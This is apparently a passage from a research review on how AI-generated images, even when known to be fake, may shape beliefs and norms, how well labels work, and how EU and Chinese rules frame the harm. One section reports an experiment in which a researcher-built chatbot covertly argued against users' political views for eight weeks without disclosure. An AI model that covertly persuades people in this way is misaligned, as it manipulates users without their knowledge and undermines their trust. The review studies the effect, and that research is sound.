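All of these experiments used images and included questions about something broader than the images themselves. They differ more in how well they meet the other two conditions for a direct test.

| Experiments | What researchers told viewers | Did the amount of exposure vary? |
|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | AI or an artist made the pictures | The mix varied, but everyone who saw pictures saw six |
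| Glickman and Sharot | AI made the pictures | No: 100 sets of three pictures, or none |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Nothing about fakeness | No: pictures, text or unrelated searches |

The experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues arguably meet all four conditions, if replacing a varied set with a uniform one counts as repeating the same kind of scene more often. But the replacement also removes counterexamples, so either the repetition or the lack of counterexamples could explain the result. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some people six bearded men and others 60.

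### How many AI pictures do people see?

The largest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in AI images, and they measure how many images are made, not how many people see them. Glickman and Sharot, for example, cite an estimate from Stability AI that 10 million people use its model, Stable Diffusion, to generate millions of images a day. Most of those images may be seen only by the person who requested them.

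Independent counts are smaller and cover only part of what people see. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results on Instagram and TikTok in Germany, Poland and Spain for subjects such as history, the pope and Donald Trump. On Instagram, no search returned more than three AI pictures in the top 30 results (10%), and some returned none. TikTok had significantly more. These were searches for newsworthy subjects, so the share in an ordinary feed could be higher or lower. The count would also miss any AI picture the researchers mistook for a photograph.

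AI pictures have become easier to make on social media platforms. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 17 of 40 platforms offered their own AI tools, and 14 of those had tools for making creative content. These counts don't measure how many people use the tools or see the results.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked because AI might have played a part in them. People across the UK saw these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. In a country of nearly 70 million people, that is roughly one view each in 15 months. There must be far more AI fakes than these, since fact-checkers examine only a small selection, but these were among the ones that attracted attention. Full Fact was certain or almost certain that AI was involved in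 only 46 of the 112.

Their report also shows how easily such research can leave out the possible effects of known fakes. They judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Counting believers is a reasonable way to assess a scam or a health hoax, but if known fakes can shift expectations, that effect would depend more on how many people see them than on how many believe them.

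The model needs the number of AI pictures that show a particular kind of person or event, so even a reliable figure for the overall share of AI pictures would not be enough. Suppose someone sees 500 pictures a day, 10% of them AI-made, and one picture in 1,000 shows a farmer. Each year they would see about 18 AI pictures of farmers and 164 real ones, and they would need about 55 years to see 1,000 of the AI pictures. On these invented figures, AI pictures could hardly change anyone's idea of farmers. The worry is more plausible for subjects that appear often in AI pictures or rarely in photographs, such as a disaster in the news or an attractive face in an advertisement.

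### Would experience or distrust protect people?

Most people don't learn about the world only from pictures. If the woman in the model had grown up among farmers and had 10,000 real memories of them, with straw hats in 10%, the AI pictures in the third row would raise her estimate only to 12.4%. If she had just 100 real memories, they would raise it to 44.6%. AI pictures should therefore have the most influence on ideas about places and people that viewers rarely encounter. For example, they may change a Norwegian's idea of streets in Lagos but probably not their idea of streets in Norway.

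Interviews offer some support for this. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) found that people with personal connections to a group or profession were often more alert to stereotypes in AI pictures of it. Their expectations may still have shifted, because people can object to a stereotype and still remember the picture. Interviewees also often preferred relatable or pleasing pictures over more accurate ones, which could affect what they choose to make and share.

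According to Mother Jones, people who can't tell what is AI-made may also come to distrust everything they see equally. AI pictures could still mislead them. If the woman in the model counts every picture, real or fake, at a tenth of its former weight, her estimate is (10 + 50) ÷ (100 + 100), or 30%, the same as if she had believed them all. Distrust protects people only if they distrust fakes more than photographs, or if they have something other than pictures to rely on.

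With 1,000 memories of real farmers as well, 10% of them in straw hats, her estimate would be 23.3% if she fully trusted all the pictures and 13.3% if she distrusted them all equally. But if she distrusted them all, she would learn little from real photographs, including any that could correct a mistake.

The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta told Mother Jones that the main risk is that trust will divide along party lines, with people coming to believe or reject things according to who says them. AI pictures might then shift each political group's expectations towards the pictures its own side shares, rather than shift the whole population in one direction. The groups' expectations could move apart while the national average stayed the same, so a survey that reported only the average would not show the change.

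### Do small effects add up?

Laboratory effects often shrink in ordinary life, where people see less of the material and have other things on their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a recent example. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers did not tell these users what it was doing.

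After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, this was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. In the same study, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Much of the difference was due to lack of exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income to the average user only two or three times in eight weeks, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. If AI pictures of any one subject are as rare as in the farmer example, experiments that show people hundreds of them in a few minutes will greatly overstate their everyday effect.

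However, more exposure didn't always mean a larger effect. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was growing. It seemed larger among people whose latest opening had come within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those whose latest had come within a week (0.059). Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, but they are what one would expect if each conversation's influence faded within days.

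Fading limits how far small effects can build up. If each week's pictures push an estimate up by a fixed amount, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades every week, then

largest possible shift = weekly push ÷ share that fades each week

Suppose each week's images shift expectations by 0.1 percentage points. If half of the accumulated shift fades every week, the total shift levels off at 0.2 points. If only 5% fades, it levels off at 2 points. If nothing fades, it grows by about 5 points a year.

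In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. At a steady rate of decline, about 16% of the effect would fade each week, and a constant stream of such conversations could build up to roughly six times the effect of one week. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of AI pictures fades.

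There is also little evidence on whether seeing more pictures has more effect. Alvero and colleagues checked whether people judged real job candidates more harshly with each additional AI face they had seen, and found no reliable trend. But ratings of how hireable the candidates seemed fell by an estimated 0.017 points per face, or 0.14 points over eight faces, which is almost the whole difference between the groups. The hireability result is therefore about as consistent with a gradual build-up as with no build-up. For trustworthiness, the estimate was close to zero.

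The chatbot experiment is also an imperfect comparison because its users read arguments against a view they already held, whereas most people have no view to defend about how many farmers wear straw hats. The experiment also can't show what disclosure would do, because the researchers didn't tell users that the chatbot was arguing against their view. These users were, however, slightly more inclined than others to think it was trying to persuade them.

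A small effect can still matter if it pushes everyone the same way. Suppose a million people each misjudge the percentage of nurses who are men, some guessing too high and others too low. Their errors largely cancel out, so the average guess may be close to the truth. If AI pictures then lower every guess by one percentage point, the average also falls by one point, and including more people doesn't correct it. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

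This argument applies better to some AI pictures than to others. Rival campaigns produce fakes that push in opposite directions, so their effects may partly cancel across the population. The default output of popular generators is more likely to push people in the same direction, because users who ask for a picture of a financial manager without further detail will mostly get the same kind of person. A common direction would keep the shift from averaging out across people, but it wouldn't stop the shift from fading within each person, so a population could remain one point away from where it would otherwise be without ever moving further.

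### What a population-level test would need

The most convincing test would change what people see in their own feeds. With participants' consent, researchers could use a browser extension to vary the number of labelled AI pictures for several months. They would need to vary the content separately from the number, so that some people saw many AI pictures with an unusual share of, say, male nurses, and others saw just as many with a realistic share. Otherwise they could not tell whether a change in people's estimates of how many nurses are men came from the mix or from AI pictures in general.

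Participants would then estimate figures that are already known, such as the real percentage of nurses who are men, and say what they think other people do and approve of. The researchers would have to check at the same time whether participants still recognised the AI pictures as fake. They should repeat the questions some weeks after the feeds return to normal to see how quickly any shift fades.

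Such a test would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, if it simply compared the groups. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce that number considerably, because the researchers could then measure how much each person changed. Velez and colleagues did this, and their margin of error was less than half what a simple comparison of their groups would have given.

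Assigning different feeds to individuals may be the wrong way to study norms, because people partly learn norms from one another. If half the pupils in a school see different pictures, they will talk to the other half, and comparing the two halves will understate the effect. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or towns to different feeds, as the Rwandan radio experiment assigned whole communities to different dramas. They would then need many more participants, because people in the same school or town tend to resemble each other.

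Comparisons between countries are cheaper but harder to interpret. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" in 37 countries, using each country's main language. They compared the share of men among the first 100 results with a measure of the country's gender inequality. Researchers could do the same with AI pictures and people's estimates, but a correlation would not show which came first, because pictures can reflect a society's expectations as well as shape them. Researchers could learn more if a platform introduced an image generator in some countries months before others. If they had begun surveying people before the first launch, they could check whether expectations changed soon after each one.

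## What can labels prevent, and what needs other defences?

Labels make people less likely to believe that a pictured event happened, at least for the next few minutes. They do less to stop people sharing the picture. Little evidence suggests that they stop the picture from changing what viewers tolerate, what they think is common or what they compare themselves with. Those effects need other defences, such as showing people fewer pictures of the same kind. Researchers have tested some of these defences, but rarely with pictures.

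### Labels lower belief more than sharing

For *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had a small banner below the image that described how the image was made ("generated using artificial intelligence"), warned that it could mislead people, or did both. Participants first said how likely they were to share or "like" the post. After some unrelated questions, they rated whether the event in the post had really happened.

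Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, with 4,356 people, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead lowered belief by 0.34.

The plain "AI-generated" label hardly changed people's willingness to share the post. It lowered willingness by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and chance could explain both figures. Forgetting probably wasn't the reason, because participants said whether they would share the post straight after seeing it. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share things because they find them entertaining or personally relevant. Labels that did not mention AI did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment, but the effects on sharing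 were generally weaker in the second.

An "AI-generated" label can therefore turn a deceptive picture into a known fake without taking it out of circulation. If people go on liking and sharing it, others will see it about as often as before and will still take its popularity as a sign that such pictures are acceptable. However, the experiments asked people what they would do with a single post, so they can't show what happens when people see labels every day. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labels may become less effective with repetition.

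### Labels also affect posts that don't have one

All the posts in those experiments were misleading, so the results can't show whether labels make people more accurate or just more doubtful. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, who each saw 24 posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, the label was missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly added to a third of the human-made ones.

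Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, raising the share of correct answers from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as photographs taken out of context. Overall, people accepted 28% of false claims with or without labels, and accepted 41% of true claims with labels compared with 43% without. These figures combine accurate and faulty labels, so they may understate the effect reliable labels would have on claims with AI images.

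Many participants apparently took "AI-generated" to mean "false", and some may have taken the lack of a label as a sign that a claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people looking out for AI pay less attention to older kinds of deception.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some images makes the others seem more real. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether each event had taken place. The two labels lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth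 as much.

Whether labels reduce belief in fakes overall then depends on how many fakes get one. If these two effects stay the same whatever the share, then

average change in belief in fakes = −0.27 × share labelled + 0.057 × share unlabelled

If platforms labelled every fake, belief would fall by 0.27 standard deviations. If they labelled a third, it would fall by only 0.05, and if they labelled fewer than about 17%, it would rise. A third is a realistic figure. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample.

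This calculation probably makes labels look worse than they are. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled genuine photographs and unlabelled fakes separately, they found a clear rise in belief only for the genuine photographs. The rise for the fakes was about half as large and could be due to chance. More confidence in genuine photographs is a benefit, especially if people have begun to doubt everything they see.

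### How many people take in the label?

In both of those experiments, people judged each post while the label was on the screen. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary reading. In that study, 2,870 UK adults read a real article about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some versions had a caption giving the picture's source. People spent an average of over a minute and a half on the page. They then chose whether to ask for the outlet's newsletter, and after that said whether AI had generated the picture.

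| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Photograph, credited to the agency | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% |

The label raised the share of people who recognised the AI image by about six percentage points. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing. Suppose that everyone who remembered the label answered "yes", and that everyone else answered like the people who had seen the same image without a label. Then the share who remembered it was

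(51.6 − 45.8) ÷ (100 − 45.8) = 11%

With groups of this size, the true figure could be from about 1% to 20%. In the earlier illustration with trivia claims, at least 40% of people had to remember a label for it to cancel the gain from repetition immediately. A source line under a news picture is less conspicuous than a warning, so a bolder label should do better. But a few minutes after seeing a labelled picture in an article like this one, most people can't be said to know that it is fake.

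Between 36.5% and 39.3% of people asked for the newsletter, with no detectable difference between types of picture. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was actually a photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about a picture's origin drive demand. However, they didn't assign those beliefs at random, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

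### What labels do to each effect

The evidence on labels is strongest for belief. The table sets it beside the evidence on other effects of fake images.

| What a fake might change | What a label does | How good the evidence is | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Lowers it by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations | Good for the first few minutes, poor for later or repeated viewings | Judging truth at first sight; labels that stay with copies |
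| Liking | Slightly lowers ratings of the picture | Poor: no study has combined labels, repetition and liking | Fewer repeat showings |
| Moral tolerance | No sign that it stops repeated wrongs from seeming milder | Fair for headlines, very poor for pictures | Moral deliberation; other people's disapproval |
| Perceived frequency | No sign that it protects people's estimates | Poor: a few short experiments | Real figures; fewer or more varied pictures |
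| Body comparison | Usually nothing, and sometimes makes women feel worse | Fair: many trials, but mostly of a single session | Unedited versions alongside; less retouching |

Warnings reduce the damage a deepfake does to the reputation of the person it depicts, but a substantial part of the damage remains. Reputation therefore falls between belief and the other effects in how much labels help.

### Early judgements and labels that travel

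Asking people whether something is true when they first see it is the best-supported way to reduce the effect of repetition on belief, at least for written claims. A platform could occasionally ask viewers whether they think a picture is real and then show them the label. Viewers could then remember their own answer as well as the label.

This defence can wear off within a week. It also targets belief, so a viewer who correctly decides that a picture is fake may still remember the scene, grow fond of it or feel less shocked the next time.

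Labels that stay with an image would help keep people from forgetting that it is fake, because they would see the label each time they saw the picture. Companies can do this mainly by attaching signed information about an image's origin to the file, as the C2PA standard does, or by hiding a signal in the picture itself, as Google's SynthID watermark does. A screenshot doesn't keep the attached information, and editing can make a watermark harder to detect. Platforms also lose information they could have kept. In the audit that LeeYouk cites, researchers uploaded content with standard marks of AI origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly stripped out the marks.

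LeeYouk presents a prototype feed that goes further than labels. Creators mark which parts of an image AI generated and explain why they used it. Viewers can choose a setting that blurs those parts and puts the explanation on top, and can keep the explanation attached when they share the image. Unlike an ordinary label, the blur hides the invented scene from viewers who leave it on, so the scene can't add to their stock of examples. LeeYouk argues that spectacular AI pictures of wars and disasters may raise people's expectations of what suffering looks like, so that real events seem minor by comparison. But the prototype has been tested with only 15 creators and 15 viewers, and the test did not measure expectations.

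### Fewer pictures, or more varied ones

Platforms could also limit how often they recommend a fake. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with removing or demoting posts that break a platform's rules, or penalising the accounts that post them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues argue that Meta should reconsider its decision to label potentially misleading AI content instead of removing it. Neither team tested these measures.

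Limiting repeat showings of the same picture would probably achieve little, because most of the effect comes from the first few viewings. Based on the curve from the text-message study of corporate wrongdoing, cutting viewings from 16 to two would reduce the drop in condemnation by less than two points out of 100.

Limiting the number of different pictures of the same kind of scene could matter more. In the farmer example, 1,000 labelled AI pictures raised a woman's estimate of the share of farmers who wear straw hats from 10% to 25.6%. If she had seen only 100 such pictures, with the same imperfect memory for labels, her estimate would have been

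(100 + 50 × 0.64) ÷ (1,000 + 100 × 0.64) = 12.4%

That is closer to the truth than the 13.6% she would have reached if she had noticed and remembered all 1,000 labels and given each labelled picture a tenth of the weight of a real one. With these numbers, showing her a tenth as many pictures keeps her estimate more accurate than perfect labelling does.

Developers could instead make the pictures more representative. This has some experimental support, since people who saw varied sets of AI faces gave less stereotyped estimates than people who saw no pictures. It also doesn't require anyone to read a label or see fewer pictures. But someone has to decide which real proportions a generator should match, and this is harder for scenes such as failed rescues, where good statistics may not exist.

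No published experiment appears to have limited recommendations of known fakes and then measured what people thought was common. The case for limiting these recommendations relies on models of memory and on experiments that compared different pictures, so it is weaker than the case for using labels to reduce belief.

### Telling people what others do and think

If pictures make something seem common, the most direct remedy is to tell people how common it is. People who know the figure have less need to judge by the examples they can remember. A platform could show the official number of families stranded after a hurricane beside invented pictures of the disaster. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI images, and people might forget a number sooner than a picture of a crying child.

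There is better evidence for showing people how others reacted. When people knew that many others had condemned a misdeed, repetition no longer made them more lenient about it. Platforms that display only likes hide such disapproval, although organised groups could easily inflate a count of negative reactions.

Accurate information can also make a problem worse. If people underestimate how many others share fakes, correcting them would make sharing seem more normal. It would then help to tell them what most people approve of as well.

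### Thinking about whether it is right to share

A label can inform people that a picture is fake, but some people share pictures they already know are fake. A re-analysis of British survey data in *Supplemental Information for Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines* found that social media users would share false political claims 17.5% of the time after identifying them as false.

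Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines*, tested moral deliberation as a remedy in five experiments with 2,509 social media users in the United States and Britain. Some participants listed reasons why it would be ethical or unethical to share particular headlines. Others thought carefully about something other than ethics, thought about ethics without deliberating, or had no prompt. Those who listed moral reasons were less willing to share fake news about business, health and politics, even when the researchers had flagged it as false. The effect was still present after a delay.

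The effect was larger for fake news that suited participants' politics, which people might be expected to excuse most readily. The effect reversed for real news, so the exercise did not simply make people reluctant to share news in general. The results also fit the idea that people became less willing to share fake news because they judged sharing it to be more wrong.

These results are among the most relevant to known fakes, because the exercise still worked when people had already seen a flag marking the news as false. But they concern headlines and stated intentions to share. The exercise also addresses sharing rather than the effects of seeing a fake, and someone who decides not to share the picture of the girl in the boat has still seen it. It is also unclear whether careful thought weakens the effect of repetition.

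The exercise is also too demanding to do for every post in a feed, so a platform would have to use a shorter prompt or save the exercise for labelled posts. London Business School's *Reflecting on ethics dampens desire to spread fake news* quotes Effron's suggestion that people "consult their moral compass before deciding what content to share". A one-line reminder to do so might have much less effect than writing out reasons.

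### What these defences cost

Most people seem to want labels. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of participants who had seen labels said they would like them on real platforms, and 14% were against. The drawbacks mainly affect people who use AI for honest purposes. If readers treat "AI-generated" as "false", they will believe an accurate newspaper report less when it is illustrated with a labelled AI image.

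Creators may also lose credit for their own work. One person interviewed by LeeYouk made magazine-style posts about finance and used AI to extend images to fit the layout, but did not disclose this for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Another interviewee described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI. This penalty discourages honest people from disclosing, and people who intend to deceive already have no reason to disclose. Labels can also be wrong. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images, but the new wording tells viewers less.

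Viewers who recognise satire gain little from a label, which may also spoil the joke. According to LeeYouk, the EU's rules therefore adapt the duty to disclose for works that are evidently artistic, fictional or satirical. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deception. But obvious satire is also the clearest case of a known fake, and if a joke about dumping excrement on protesters makes contempt for them seem normal, it does so without deceiving anyone. The rules are therefore most lenient towards some of the fakes whose effects depend least on belief.

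Limits on recommendation would harm satirists more than labels do, because limits reduce the audience for a joke. Platforms would also have to decide which jokes demean people and which criticise the powerful. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, half of the 18 participants already worried about the power labelling would give platforms or authorities. Moral deliberation harms satirists less, because users can decide for themselves that sharing a joke is fine.

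### What lawmakers assume about harm

The EU's main labelling rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that they began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide image generators must put machine-readable marks in the output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) says that generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the marks. Providers that fail to add them risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

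Kovalchuk (2026) notes in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the Commission presents the rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. The definition of a deepfake reflects this aim, covering content that resembles existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A video of politicians as Lego figures committing war crimes would probably not qualify, because nobody would take it for a recording. A realistic fake does qualify, but Article 50 doesn't limit how often people see it once it is labelled. Lawmakers have in effect assumed that the harm comes from mistaking a fake for a record of something real.

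China's rules are broader. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that since September 2025 they have required labels on all AI-generated text, audio, video and images, both in a form people can notice and in the file's metadata. The rules also penalise removing a label or labelling human-made content as AI-generated. Under a rule this broad, nobody has to decide which pictures might deceive. If people and companies complied, few fakes would lack a label, which would reduce the problem of unlabelled fakes seeming more real. The penalties for removal address the loss of labels when people copy images. But the rules work by telling viewers where something came from, so they offer no obvious protection against effects that persist when viewers know an image is fake.

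The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, reflects a different view of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying AI systems for this purpose and people from using them. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the prohibition also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to general-purpose systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

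A label would not make these images lawful. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the ban by describing non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence that harms the victim's dignity, autonomy and private life. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the law, says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. Neither objection depends on viewers thinking the image is genuine. The depiction of the person must be realistic, but the setting need not be. The ban would apply to an intimate image of a real woman on the surface of the Moon, even though it would deceive nobody about where she had been.

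Some of the harm may come from what victims expect other people to do. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that such images have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. Even if a woman is sure people will know an image is fake, she might withdraw from public life because she fears how they will treat her after seeing it, and a label does not remove that fear.

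For child sexual abuse material, the regulation also cites an effect on norms. It says that AI systems that produce such material "risk normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children", and it includes wholly synthetic material. Lawmakers have thus accepted that an image might change what people tolerate even if it doesn't record a real event. The experiments on repeated wrongdoing only weakly support that claim, since they mostly used headlines about much milder acts and found changes of a few points. But the case for the ban doesn't depend on them, because the regulation also cites direct threats to children's safety and rights.

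The ban would be a poor model for regulating images of ordinary scenes. To limit its effect on free expression, lawmakers restricted the part about intimate images to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and excluded cartoonish and physically impossible bodies. Fake images of kitchens, farmers and flooded streets often have no identifiable victim, and no single image does noticeable harm. Any effect they have on expectations comes from their number and similarity, which neither Article 50 nor the ban restricts.

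To work, a ban also has to reduce the supply of the images. On 3 December, the day after the EU ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.
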